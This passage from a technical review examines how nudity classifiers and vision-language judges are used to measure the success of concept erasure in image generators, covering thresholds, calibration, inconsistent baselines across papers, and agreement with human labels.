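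Researchers who use extra classes must also decide how to combine them. Akyon and Temizel trained a network with five classes (normal, drawing, sexy, hentai and porn) and tested it on two datasets with different labels. For the NudeNet dataset, they kept "sexy" as its own category. For the other, which had only "safe" and "adult", they counted "sexy" as adult. If the network gives a picture 0.25 for normal, 0.05 for drawing, 0.45 for sexy, 0.05 for hentai and 0.20 for porn, its top label is "sexy". The picture would then count as "adult" on the second dataset but not as "nude" on NudeNet.

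The "sexy" category also meant different things in the two training collections they studied. In LSPD, which they used for the five-class network, it covered explicit nudity, bikinis, lingerie and cleavage, while in the NudeNet dataset it excluded explicit nudity. They concluded that the category was poorly defined and not useful in real-world settings. They also found only small differences between most of the networks they trained, which suggests that improving the labels would help more than changing the network again.

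A whole-image classifier can learn to recognise sexual acts, poses and clothed but suggestive pictures if the labels include them, but its single score doesn't show which of these it detected. If most nudes in the training data were photographed in bedrooms, the network may have learned to give bedrooms higher scores, and it may then miss a nude in an unusual setting. A body-part detector can make similar mistakes, but its boxes let a researcher check which parts of the image it responded to.

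### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. It cuts the image into pieces, turns them into vectors and places these beside the vectors for the question's words. It then generates an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A researcher can ask "Does this image show exposed genitals?" and change the definition of sexual content by rewriting the question, without retraining the model.

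The simplest output is "yes" or "no". Some models also output the probability of each possible next token, which allows a finer score. If a model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.54 and "safe" 0.36, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens, the score for "unsafe" is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36), or 0.60. Researchers can also show the model reference pictures before asking the question, or allow "don't know" as an answer.

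#### ImageGuard

Kim and colleagues use a model of this type, ImageGuard, as their main measure of nudity and report NudeNet alongside it. ImageGuard comes from *T2ISafety* (2025), a benchmark for image generators. ImageGuard is InternLM-XComposer2, an existing vision-language model, fine-tuned on instructions that describe the task, define the categories and specify the answer format. One instruction covers both toxic content and violations of privacy. The model outputs whether the image is safe and, if not, the category, so measuring nudity requires the category as well as the verdict.

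Kim and colleagues justify the change by saying that older detectors often misclassify synthetic images and that a vision-language model can interpret the context of a picture. Both reasons are plausible, but their source for the first is the paper that introduced ImageGuard, whose developers had an interest in showing that a new evaluator was needed.

The measured rate depends heavily on the classifier. For the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, it is 51.00% with ImageGuard and 29.67% with NudeNet. The gap alone doesn't show which rate is more accurate, since the researchers set NudeNet to ignore buttocks and used a fairly strict threshold. They also used ImageGuard to select the nude images for training their own method, so it is not a completely independent measure of that method's results.

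#### General models as judges

Researchers can also use a general-purpose model without fine-tuning it. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* tested six vision-language models and found that their judgements were uncertain when they relied on their built-in notion of safety. The paper instead gives the model a written explanation of what makes a particular kind of picture unsafe, then asks whether the picture contains that content. This improved accuracy, especially for categories that the models' safety training had not covered. Sexual content is a standard part of such training, so the gain for nudity may be smaller.

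The question put to a model determines what its answer can measure. Kim and colleagues also showed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking an original picture and four altered versions from competing methods. They asked it to choose the best version, putting removal of nudity first, faithfulness to the original second and naturalness third. It chose their own method in 74.0% of 50 cases, while people shown the same cases chose it 49.2% of the time. Both figures measure how often their method was preferred, not how often nudity remained. The model would have to choose a version even if all four still showed a nude.

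A vision-language model can in principle tell a medical photograph from pornography, and it can apply a definition its developers did not anticipate. But a small change in wording can change the answer, and a written explanation may not reflect how the model produced its answer. Some models also refuse to discuss explicit pictures. The researcher then has to decide how to count refusals, and leaving them out could remove the images that matter most.

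### Commercial moderation services

Platforms can also send pictures to a company and receive scores. OpenAI's moderation service, which Han and Lee combined with NudeNet, works this way. The documentation for Hive's *Visual Moderation*, another such service, describes a broad class for explicit pictures, "general_nsfw", and another for milder ones, "general_suggestive". It also lists narrower classes, such as sexual activity, sex toys, and male and female nudity. Pictures that score highly in the narrower explicit classes usually score highly in "general_nsfw" too.

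Suppose a picture of a dancer in underwear gets 0.10 for "general_nsfw", 0.85 for "general_suggestive" and 0.03 for female nudity. A platform that allows lingerie would use the first score and publish the picture, while a children's website would use the second and block it. Hive lets its customers choose which score to use. For explicit content, it suggests combining the broad explicit class with the classes for realistic pictures and sexual intent.

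This range of classes lets researchers separate bare skin from sexual activity, but outsiders usually can't inspect the network or its training data. The company can also replace the model behind the service. A researcher who repeats a test a year later may then get different scores for the same files, and without a saved copy of the old model, nobody can find out why.

### Why a score of 0.6 is not a 60% probability

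The worked examples for the vision transformer and the vision-language model both ended with a score of 0.60. This means a 60% chance that the picture is sexual only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 60% of the pictures with a score of 0.6 really are sexual, about 90% of those with 0.9 are, and so on. Softmax doesn't guarantee calibration. It only ensures that the scores are positive and add up to 1, which it does for any set of logits.

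The usual training method can push scores away from the true probabilities. For each training picture, the penalty is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the score of the correct label, so it falls from 0.51 at a score of 0.6 to 0.01 at 0.99. Training can therefore keep reducing the penalty by making scores more extreme, even after the network labels every training picture correctly. The network may then give equally extreme scores to new pictures that it labels incorrectly.

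NudeNet's scores are even harder to read as probabilities. YOLOv8's training method links the class score to how well the box fits the object, so a score of 0.6 for an exposed breast may partly reflect a badly placed box, even if the breast is obvious. Each score also applies to one box, not to the whole image. CLIP cosines are not probabilities, so a cosine of 0.21 doesn't mean a 21% chance of nudity. OpenAI warned users in the documentation for an early version of its moderation service that the scores were not probabilities.

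To check calibration, a researcher needs pictures with human labels. Suppose 200 pictures score close to 0.6 and people call 90 of them sexual. The true share is 45%, so the classifier is overconfident in this range. One common correction, Platt scaling, fits two constants *a* and *b* to the labelled pictures:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*az* + *b*))

Here *z* is the difference between the two logits, which was 0.4 in the vision transformer example. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, the formula returns the original score of 0.60. If the labelled pictures give *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −0.4, it returns 0.45, which matches the human labels. The correction doesn't change how the pictures rank, so it can't fix a classifier that scores a harmless picture higher than a pornographic one.

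Researchers often summarise calibration with a single figure, the expected calibration error. They group pictures with similar scores, measure the gap between the average score and the true share of sexual pictures in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of pictures in each group. If 800 other pictures score about 0.05 and 4% of them are sexual, their gap is 0.01. The gap for the 200 pictures near 0.6 is 0.15, so the overall error is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.038. This figure is small because most of the pictures were easy to classify. The error is still large for the doubtful pictures, which matter most when the threshold is near 0.6.

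A threshold can work with uncalibrated scores as long as sexual images generally score higher than others, and researchers can choose the threshold from labelled examples. But the same threshold may not be equally strict on two classifiers, and the average of uncalibrated scores doesn't estimate the share of images that are sexual.

Calibration can also fail when the share of sexual images changes, and concept erasure aims to reduce that share. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on a collection in which half the pictures are sexual. A picture with a score of 0.6 then has a 60% chance of being sexual, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Since the two kinds are equally common, a sexual picture must be 1.5 times as likely as a non-sexual one to get that score. Now suppose a researcher alters a generator so that only 2% of its pictures are sexual, but each kind otherwise looks the same as before.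 The odds before considering the score are 0.02 to 0.98, and multiplying them by 1.5 gives about 0.031 to 1. A picture with a score of 0.6 now has only about a 3% chance of being sexual.

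## How scores become a reported number

Before a detector's scores become a published figure, researchers have to choose which release of the detector to run, how high a score must be to count, which classes count as nudity, and whether to add up body parts or images. In a hypothetical test, a body-part detector such as NudeNet finds these exposed parts in three generated images:

| Image | Exposed parts and their scores |
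|---|---|
| A | Breast 0.82, breast 0.71, belly 0.64 |
| B | Armpit 0.66, foot 0.61 |
| C | Buttocks 0.50 |

With a threshold of 0.6 and every exposed part included, there are five detections, and the flagged rate is two in three. Other rules give other results for the same scores:

| Threshold | Parts that count | Detections | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | All | 5 | A and B |
| 0.6 | All except feet, bellies and armpits | 2 | A |
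| 0.45 | All | 6 | A, B and C |
| 0.45 | All except feet, bellies and armpits | 3 | A and C |

The first and last rules both give a flagged rate of two in three, but they flag different images.

The same change can also affect the two measures differently. If a safety method covers the chest in image A but leaves the belly bare, the number of detections under the first rule falls from five to three, while the flagged rate stays at two in three.

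### Body parts or images

The gap between the two measures is largest when the images are very explicit. In *Selective Amnesia*, Heng and Soh (2023) generated 1,000 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4 from a single prompt for a photo of a naked person. NudeNet made 3,845 detections in its exposed classes, nearly four per image. After the researchers trained the model to forget nudity, the total fell by 80%, to 768. That total doesn't show how many images still contained nudity. The detector would still flag 77% of the images if each detection was in a different one, but only 19% if each flagged image had four detections.

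Papers sometimes confuse the number of detections with the number of flagged images. For FLUX.1-dev, a slower version of FLUX.1 Schnell, Konovalova and colleagues give a total of 605 on the I2P prompts and describe it as the quantity of explicit content detected. They took their baseline figures from an earlier paper, *EraseAnything*. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (Jain, Shibuya and colleagues, 2024) gives the same total, and the same figures for seven erasure methods, as numbers of flagged images. The figures are almost certainly detections, because the 605 is the exact sum of 406 "common", 161 female and 38 male items. An image with a bare breast and a bare belly would probably belong in two of these groups, so counts of images would normally add up to more than the total.

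### Settings in recent papers

Thresholds of 0.45 and 0.6 are both common, and researchers often take them from the papers they compare their results with. Jain and colleagues follow earlier papers in using 0.45 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.6 for FLUX.1-dev. They argue, reasonably, that this gives a controlled comparison within each test, but it also prevents readers from comparing the two generators' results directly.

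Class lists vary even more. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Prompts*, count all nine of NudeNet's exposed classes. Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, use NudeNet to detect "any body parts", which, taken literally, would include feet.

| Paper | Threshold | Classes that count | Figure reported |
|---|---|---|---|
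| Heng and Soh | 0.6 | Nine exposed classes | Detections |
| Li and colleagues | 0.6 | Nine exposed classes | Count for each class |
| Konovalova and colleagues | 0.6 | Nine exposed classes | Detections |
| Jain and colleagues, most prompt sets | 0.45 | Six, without feet, bellies or armpits | Flagged rate |
| Jain and colleagues, Ring-A-Bell prompts | 0.45 | Four, also without buttocks or male breasts | Flagged rate |
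| Yin and colleagues | 0.45 | "Any body parts" | Flagged rate |

Ring-A-Bell is a collection of prompts for testing whether erased concepts can return. Jain and colleagues score it with version 2 of NudeNet, because Ring-A-Bell's developers did, and score most of their other prompt sets with version 3.4. The two versions can give the same body part different scores, so a threshold of 0.45 may be stricter in one than the other.

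When a paper doesn't state the version, the class names can indicate it. Version 2 has a class called EXPOSED_BREAST_F, which version 3.4 calls FEMALE_BREAST_EXPOSED. Li and colleagues don't state their version, but the class names they use follow the newer pattern.

A class list also doesn't guarantee that the count excludes what researchers meant to leave out. Heng and Soh trained a model to forget nudity, and NudeNet reported 83 exposed female breasts and no male ones in the images it generated from I2P prompts. When they looked at the images, they found that NudeNet often labelled male breasts as female. Removing the male class from the list would not have removed those detections.

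Some studies use two classifiers, such as Q16 and NudeNet, and count an image if either one flags it. The combined rate is at least the higher of the two separate rates and at most their sum. For example, if Q16 flags 30% of the images and NudeNet flags 10%, the combined rate is between 30% and 40%, depending on how many images both flag.

### Three totals for one model

Published results give detection totals of 646, 809 and 810 for the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the I2P prompts. The first is the figure from Kumar and colleagues cited at the start of this account of testing. The second is the sum of the classes in a table by Heng and Soh, who don't print a total. The highest and lowest totals differ by 164 detections, although the model had no safety training in either case.

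The stated threshold doesn't explain the difference, because it is 0.6 for all three. Feet, bellies and armpits don't explain it either:

| | Kumar and colleagues | Heng and Soh |
|---|---|---|
| Feet, bellies and armpits | 342 | 424 |
| Other exposed parts | 304 | 385 |
| Total | 646 | 809 |

These three classes make up 53% of the first total and 52% of the second. Kumar and colleagues' figures are about a fifth lower in both rows. If they had left out a common class that Heng and Soh counted, the figure in one row would have fallen much more than the other.

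The reported number also depends on the detector's version and the images it scores. Heng and Soh say they used the open-source NudeNet classifier but don't give its version. They generated one image per prompt with the seeds supplied in I2P, using 50 steps and a guidance scale of 7.5, which controls how strongly the model follows the prompt. A different seed, number of steps or guidance scale would have produced different images.

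A rough calculation suggests that new seeds alone would not explain the difference of 163 detections between the two totals. If each flagged image contains two detections, the 809 detections come from about 400 images. The number of flagged images would then vary by about 20 (the square root of 400) from one set of seeds to another, and the number of detections by about 40. Two such runs would typically differ by only 50 or 60 detections. A different detector version or a consistent difference in how the researchers generated the images is a more likely explanation, but the published details aren't enough to tell which.

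The totals of 810 and 809 are so close that the two tests probably used nearly the same set-up, or one figure may come from the other. Their agreement therefore isn't good evidence that 809 is more accurate than 646.

Jain and colleagues report that 17.8% of the same model's images were flagged. If they used all 4,703 prompts, that is about 837 images, which is more than Heng and Soh's total detections. Only 385 of Heng and Soh's detections belong to the six classes that Jain and colleagues use for most prompt sets, and those could flag at most 8.2% of the images. The lower threshold of 0.45 probably explains part of the difference. Jain and colleagues give the detector version and class list for their other prompt sets but not for I2P, so it isn't possible to work out how much.

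### Comparisons within one table

None of this makes the individual papers' comparisons worthless. When researchers apply the same rule to every model, a generous class list or a low threshold raises all the figures, and the order of the models may not change. The class counts that Heng and Soh published for I2P make it possible to check this:

| Model | Nine exposed classes | Without feet, bellies and armpits |
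|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 809 | 385 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 555 | 210 |
| Selective Amnesia | 292 | 118 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (medium) | 204 | 71 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 133 | 47 |

Leaving out the classes for feet, bellies and armpits cuts every total by more than half but doesn't change their order. It does change the size of each improvement. Compared with the original model, Safe Latent Diffusion reduces detections by 75% with all nine classes and by 82% without those three. The order could also change if one method mostly removed bare breasts and another mostly removed bare bellies.

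### Comparisons between papers

Jain and colleagues and Yin and colleagues both tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 and several altered versions on what appears to be the same list of 142 prompts. Both used NudeNet with a threshold of 0.45, and they reported these flagged rates:

| Model | Jain and colleagues | Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.7% | 92.25% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.0% | 7.75% |
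| RECE | 5.63% | 15.49% |
| Receler | 4.93% | 26.76% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 15.49% | 14.00% (copied) |

For the original model, the rates correspond to 99 and 131 images. The class lists may account for the extra 32, since Jain and colleagues ignore feet, bellies and armpits, while Yin and colleagues seem to include them. But the altered models may also differ, because separate training runs of the same method can give different results.

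These differences could easily mislead someone comparing the papers' new methods. Jain and colleagues' method has a flagged rate of 0.70%, or one image, and Yin and colleagues' has 2.11%, or three images. The lower rate doesn't by itself show that the first method is better, because the test used for the second flagged far more images from the original model.

### Copied baselines

Retesting every earlier method takes time and computing power, so researchers often copy published results into their own tables. A single table can then have the same problems as a comparison between papers. If a researcher copied the total of 809 for the original model but tested a new method with a set-up that would have given the original model 646, a method that did nothing would seem to reduce nudity by 20%.

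The Erased Stable Diffusion result in the table above may be a real example. Yin and colleagues copied results when they judged the experimental settings to be the same, and ran the other tests themselves. Their own tests gave higher rates than Jain and colleagues' tests for the original model and the other three methods, but the rate they copied for Erased Stable Diffusion is lower. Erased Stable Diffusion therefore looks better than RECE and Receler in their table, but is the worst of the four methods in Jain and colleagues' results. The copied rate probably comes from a test that flagged fewer images.

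Another figure in Yin and colleagues' paper doesn't fit the number of images. For Ring-A-Bell prompts, they report a copied rate of 1.10% for Receler, but the rates from their own tests in that column all correspond to whole numbers of images out of 142. One image in 142 would be 0.70% and two would be 1.41%, so 1.10% can't come from 142 images. It is close to one in 95, or 1.05%, and Jain and colleagues report that the published Ring-A-Bell sets contain 95 prompts each. The copied figure may therefore come from a different set of prompts, yet the table ranks Receler second, ahead of Yin and colleagues' own method at 5.63%.

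Even prompt sets with the same name can differ. Jain and colleagues note that some earlier papers tested methods on other versions of the Ring-A-Bell and P4D prompt sets because the originals were not yet available. They also could not reproduce the full table of results for the SAFREE method, so they reported their own. They copied some Ring-A-Bell baselines after rerunning one of those tests to check that their set-up gave similar results.

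At a minimum, researchers can run the original model through their own set-up and compare the result with the published baseline. This check takes little work and catches many problems. Results from different papers can agree closely. For FLUX.1 Schnell on I2P, *FlowErase-RL* reports 602 detections and Konovalova and colleagues report 612, a difference of less than 2%.

### What a paper needs to state

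For other researchers to reproduce a figure, the paper should state:

- the detector's exact version, including the network and input size if there are several
- the threshold and every class that counts
- whether the figure counts body parts or images, and how many images there were
- the rule for combining classifiers, if there is more than one
- the generator's version, the exact prompt file, the seeds and the number of images per prompt
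- the image size, sampling method, number of steps and guidance scale
- which baseline figures are copied, and from where

Researchers could also publish the class and score of every detected body part, with an ID for its image. Readers could then apply a different threshold or class list to the same results, as in the example with three images, without anyone having to share the explicit pictures. The file would need to include low-scoring detections, because readers can't apply a threshold of 0.45 to a list that omits scores below 0.6.

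## How closely classifiers match human judgements

A paper can state all these settings and still report a figure that people would dispute after looking at the images. Researchers find out how far to trust a classifier through agreement studies, which compare its labels with human labels for the same images.

### How an agreement study works

The images should come from the models the researchers want to evaluate, since a classifier may do well on photographs and badly on generated pictures. A random sample is simplest, but it contains few positives when sexual images are rare. If 2% of a model's images are sexual, a sample of 400 will include only about eight.

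Researchers can instead label a larger share of the flagged images than of the others, then weight the results to correct for this. Suppose a classifier flags 300 of 10,000 images, and people label 200 of the flagged images and 200 of the others. Each labelled image then stands for 1.5 images if it was flagged and 48.5 if it was not. If people find one sexual image among the 200 unflagged ones, that suggests the classifier missed nearly 50 in the whole set.

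Annotators should work blind, without knowing which model made an image or how the classifier scored it. Someone who knows that a picture came from a "safe" model may judge it more leniently. Konovalova and colleagues tested whether their method removed objects from pictures by having two annotators each judge 120 images per object, without knowing which came from the altered model. They then averaged the two annotators' results. An average is enough to estimate how often an object appears, but an image-by-image comparison with a classifier usually needs one agreed label per image.

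The last step is to run each classifier on the labelled images at a threshold chosen beforehand. If researchers pick the threshold that gives the best agreement on those same images, the measured agreement will be too high.

### The study of 400 generated images

Leng and colleagues needed a classifier for 82,880 images, which seven generators had produced from 1,184 prompts. They compared three candidates with the labels that their two annotators had agreed on for a random sample of 400 generated images:

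| Classifier | Agreement with people | Images out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 89.2% | 357 |
| Unsafe Diffusion classifier | 73.5% | 294 |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 59.0% | 236 |

The Unsafe Diffusion classifier, named after the 2023 study that introduced it, adds a small network for each unsafe category to CLIP's image network.

With 400 images, the margin of error is about three percentage points for the moderation service and five for the safety checker, so chance can't explain the gaps. Leng and colleagues had good reason to choose the moderation service for their study.

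The results are much weaker evidence about sexual content, because it was only one of the five categories that counted as unsafe and the researchers report only the overall agreement. All of the safety checker's stored concepts are sexual, so it was not designed to recognise violent or political pictures and probably scored poorly on those. It could be the best of the three at detecting nudity and still come last in this test.

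The sample is also too small to measure accuracy on each generator separately. If the images were split evenly, about 57 came from each generator, so the margin of error is about eight points even for the moderation service. The service could be noticeably less accurate on some generators than on others, and this test would probably not detect it.

### Percentage agreement and kappa

As with two annotators, a classifier's percentage agreement with people can be high simply because sexual images are rare. If people label 10 of 100 images as sexual and a classifier flags none, they agree on 90% of the images. The agreement expected by chance is also 0.10 × 0 + 0.90 × 1 = 0.90, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.

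Suppose another classifier flags 8 of the 10 sexual images and 10 of the other 90. It agrees with people on only 88 images, but its kappa is about 0.51. A classifier that flags nothing therefore scores higher on percentage agreement than one that finds most of the sexual images.

Chen and colleagues compared NudeNet with their experts' labels for 8,015 images and found that it was 81.80% accurate. Since 16.04% of the images showed nudity, a classifier that never flagged anything would have been more accurate, at 83.96%.

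That comparison may be slightly off, because the classifier results seem to rest on different labels. For horror, the paper gives each classifier's accuracy, recall and F1 score (which combines precision and recall). These figures are consistent only if about 29.2% of the images showed horror, but the paper puts the share at 21.51%. *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), which presents an earlier version of the benchmark, gives 29.25% for disturbing images and 19.1% for sexually explicit ones. If the NudeNet result also uses the earlier labels, a classifier that never flags anything would be 80.9% accurate. With either set of labels, NudeNet's accuracy is within about two points of that classifier's. NudeNet may still find many of the nudes, but its accuracy doesn't measure that.

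The horror results are complete enough to calculate kappa. VQA in this table is a vision-language model that answers a question about each image:

| Classifier | Accuracy on horror | Kappa (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| VQA | 89.25% | 0.76 |
| CLIP | 74.57% | 0.35 |
| Unsafe Diffusion classifier | 73.61% | 0.17 |

CLIP and the Unsafe Diffusion classifier differ in accuracy by one percentage point, but CLIP's kappa is twice as high. The Unsafe Diffusion classifier detected only about 16% of the horror images, and most of its accuracy came from correctly labelling the many images without horror.

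Kappa can't be calculated for the classifiers in the 400-image study without knowing how many images people labelled unsafe. If people and the moderation service each marked 40% of the images as unsafe, their 89.2% agreement would mean a kappa of 0.78. If they each marked 15%, it would mean a kappa of 0.58. If people marked 41% as unsafe, a classifier that never flagged anything would have agreed with them as often as the safety checker did, at 59.0%.

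Kappa also depends on how common sexual images are, so researchers should ideally publish four counts: sexual images flagged, sexual images missed, non-sexual images flagged, and non-sexual images passed. Readers can then calculate whichever measure they prefer.

### Measures that need no threshold

Percentage agreement and kappa depend on the threshold, so a classifier that gives sexual images higher scores than other images can still do badly on both measures if its threshold is too high or too low. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve avoids this by plotting recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen sexual image scores higher than a randomly chosen non-sexual one, with ties counted as half.

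For example, suppose a classifier scores three images that people judged sexual at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four that they judged non-sexual at 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. These images form 12 pairs of one sexual and one non-sexual image. The sexual image scored 0.9 ranks above all four non-sexual images, and those scored 0.6 and 0.4 each rank above three. The AUC is therefore 10/12, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ordering would give 1. The classifier would agree with people on five of the seven images at a threshold of 0.8 and on six at 0.35.

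AUC is useful for choosing between classifiers before setting a threshold. It also suits classifiers that supply a training reward, since the generator learns from differences in score between images. It doesn't change when sexual images become rarer, as long as the mix of images within the sexual and non-sexual groups stays the same. In the 400-image study, it could have helped to show whether the safety checker's thresholds were badly set or its scores were poor.

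AUC is less helpful for judging a published flagged rate, which comes from one threshold. Halving all seven scores in the example would leave the AUC at 0.83, but no image would reach a threshold of 0.6. AUC also requires a score for each image. With NudeNet, researchers can use the highest body-part score if they keep the low-scoring detections. A vision-language model that answers only "yes" or "no" doesn't provide enough information for a full curve.

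Rank correlation is a better choice when people give graded ratings, such as "not sexual", "suggestive" and "explicit". Spearman's version replaces the scores with ranks. When there are no ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of items and *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks. A ρ of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. If people and a classifier rank five images in the same order except for swapping second and third place, Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

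### Human checks on vision-language judges

Chen and colleagues used their human labels to choose between NudeNet, CLIP, the Unsafe Diffusion classifier and VQA, and picked VQA for its accuracy and flexibility. They asked VQA whether each image showed any of a list of keywords, and counted the image as positive if the probability of "yes" was above 0.5. For nudity the keywords were "nudity", "sex", "seductive" and "genitalia", so an image of a clothed person in a seductive pose could count as positive.

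The earlier version of the benchmark tested three of these classifiers, but not NudeNet, on five categories. VQA had the highest accuracy in every category except hateful images, which made up only 2.03% of the images. Chen and colleagues explain that the Unsafe Diffusion classifier gained accuracy on hateful and political images by being less sensitive to them. A classifier that never flagged an image as hateful would have been almost 98% accurate in that category, so VQA's lower accuracy there is little evidence of which classifier is better at finding hateful images.

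People and classifiers differed most over abstract and artistic images. Sexual content was also difficult, because people vary in how open they are about it. VQA tended to label images with unclear faces as disturbing, especially those from the 4chan prompts. A safety method that damages faces could therefore seem to make a model's images more disturbing.

A bigger limitation is that all 8,015 labelled images came from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. The researchers then used VQA to score images from 13 versions of the model with concept erasure. Those images may contain more half-covered bodies and damaged figures, and the human labels don't show how accurate VQA is on them.

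*T2ISafety*, the paper that introduced ImageGuard, describes a larger labelling effort that produced 68,000 labelled images. Ten annotators worked from written definitions of each unsafe category. Two people labelled each image independently, a third joined if they disagreed, and the majority decided. The researchers tested on about 2,000 images generated from prompts they had not used for training, and on some real-world images. They report that ImageGuard clearly outperformed earlier evaluators in a comparison that included Stable Diffusion's safety checker and several general vision-language models.

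ImageGuard had an advantage in this test because its training labels followed the same definitions and procedure as the test labels, while the other evaluators had learned different rules. The researchers also tested ImageGuard on existing safety datasets, which is a fairer comparison.

The labels cover six kinds of harmful content and three kinds of privacy violation, so an overall score doesn't measure performance on nudity alone. Annotators chose only the main category when an image fitted several. A picture that was both violent and sexual could be labelled as violence alone, and an evaluator that called it sexual would be counted as choosing the wrong category.

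### Agreement on images and agreement on models

A classifier can agree with people on most images and still be wrong about which of two models is safer. Suppose two models each produce 100 images. Model A makes 10 sexual images, all photographic, and model B makes 14, all drawings. Two classifiers, neither of which flags any non-sexual images, give these results:

| | Model A | Model B | Agreement on all 200 images |
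|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 14 | |
| Classifier that misses half the drawings | 10 | 7 | 96.5% |
| Classifier that misses half of everything | 5 | 7 | 94.0% |

The classifier that agrees more often with human judgements ranks the models in the wrong order, because most of its mistakes are on images from model B. The other classifier makes more mistakes, but they are spread evenly across the models, so its ranking is correct.

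The human labels from Leng and colleagues, Chen and colleagues and *T2ISafety* all test whether classifiers agree with people on single images. The evidence about whole models comes mostly from comparing one classifier with another. For example, *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) measured violence with both GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, and Q16. Across various models and settings, the two sets of safety scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.943, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship.

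A high Pearson correlation can hide disagreement about models with similar scores. Kim and colleagues give the share of images with nudity according to ImageGuard and NudeNet for seven models:

| Model | ImageGuard | NudeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 51.00% | 29.67% |
| SPM | 25.00% | 14.00% |
| Co-Erasing | 8.33% | 3.67% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 8.00% | 3.00% |
| AGE | 8.00% | 4.33% |
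| RECE | 6.33% | 4.67% |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 2.67% | 1.33% |

The Pearson correlation between the two columns is above 0.99, but Spearman's is only about 0.72. Both evaluators rank Kim and colleagues' method first and the original model and SPM last, but they order the other four differently. ImageGuard ranks RECE as safer than Erased Stable Diffusion, while NudeNet ranks it as less safe. The rates all fit a test of 300 images per model, in which case those two methods would differ by five images under each evaluator. Such a small gap could easily be due to chance, so the difference in ranking doesn't show that either evaluator is wrong.

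In their main comparison, Leng and colleagues found that five generators built on multimodal language models produced more unsafe images than two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5. They then repeated the comparison with the Unsafe Diffusion classifier. For one set of 30 detailed prompts, the moderation service had given all five generators a higher unsafe rate than either Stable Diffusion model. The Unsafe Diffusion classifier gave one of the five, Janus, a rate of 31.3%, below the 38.3% and 33.7% for the Stable Diffusion models.

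The researchers describe the two sets of results as consistent. On simple averages over their five prompt sets, they are, since all five multimodal models still have higher rates than the Stable Diffusion models. But for Janus and another model, TokenFlow, the difference is only about one percentage point. The broad finding therefore holds with either classifier, but the claim about those two models is much less certain.

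Two classifiers can also agree because they make the same mistakes, especially if they were trained on similar images. To check directly which of two models produces sexual images more often, researchers need human labels for images from both. If the true rates are 10% and 14%, they would have to label about 1,000 images from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a gap as large as the one between 51% and 8%, 50 images from each would be plenty.

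## Error rates and what they do to a reported percentage

A classifier that misses sexual images makes the reported percentage too low, and one that flags non-sexual images makes it too high. Accuracy and kappa combine these two errors into a single number. Recall and the false-positive rate measure them separately, so a reader can use both to estimate how far a reported percentage is likely to be from the true one.

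### NudeNet and Q16 on DataIGM

Liu and colleagues tested NudeNet and Q16 on DataIGM, a dataset they built in 2025. Its nudity test set contains 7,600 images from the NudeNet dataset, 2,000 from LAION (the web images that Stable Diffusion was trained on) and 8,000 that unaltered Stable Diffusion generated. Half of the images from each source show nudity. NudeNet had to detect at least one of six exposed body parts to flag an image, and feet, bellies and armpits didn't count.

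| Classifier | Source of images | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | NudeNet dataset | 98.96% | 49.89% | 0.52% |
| NudeNet | LAION | 98.65% | 51.07% | 0.70% |
| NudeNet | Generated | 99.58% | 56.86% | 0.24% |
| Q16 | NudeNet dataset | 69.24% | 38.74% | 17.2% |
| Q16 | LAION | 87.48% | 23.30% | 3.3% |
| Q16 | Generated | 88.38% | 5.78% | 0.76% |

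The paper doesn't give the false-positive rates, but they follow from the other figures. When nude and other images are equally common, precision is recall divided by the sum of recall and the false-positive rate, so:

false-positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

For NudeNet on generated images, this is 0.5686 × 0.0042 / 0.9958, or about 0.24%.

NudeNet's flags were nearly always right in this test, but it missed 43% to 50% of the nude images. Q16 flagged about 231 of the 4,000 nude generated images, and its accuracy on generated images was 52.51%. A classifier that never flagged anything would have scored 50%.

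Liu and colleagues suggest that Q16 did badly because generated images differ from the photographs it learned from, a problem known as distribution shift. Its training data also had little to do with nudity, so Qu and colleagues left Q16 out of their test of sexual content. Both explanations probably apply. On the two collections of real pictures, Q16's recall exceeded its false-positive rate by 20 to 22 percentage points, which is weak but better than guessing. The gap was only five points on generated images.

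The labels for the generated images seem to come from the prompts, which came in pairs that differed only in whether they asked for nudity. If Stable Diffusion produced a clothed man when asked for a naked man under a waterfall, NudeNet would have been right to pass the picture, but the pass would count as a miss. Such mislabeled images probably explain few of the misses, because a classifier that Liu and colleagues trained on DataIGM matched 99.16% of the labels on the generated test images. That classifier learned from the same kind of prompts, though, so it may have relied partly on cues other than nudity.

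### A check of each body part

To look more closely at NudeNet's mistakes, Liu and colleagues hand-picked 300 images with easily recognisable nudity from each source. They checked NudeNet's output for each of the six body parts, for a total of 1,800 checks per source. The error counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper's appendix.

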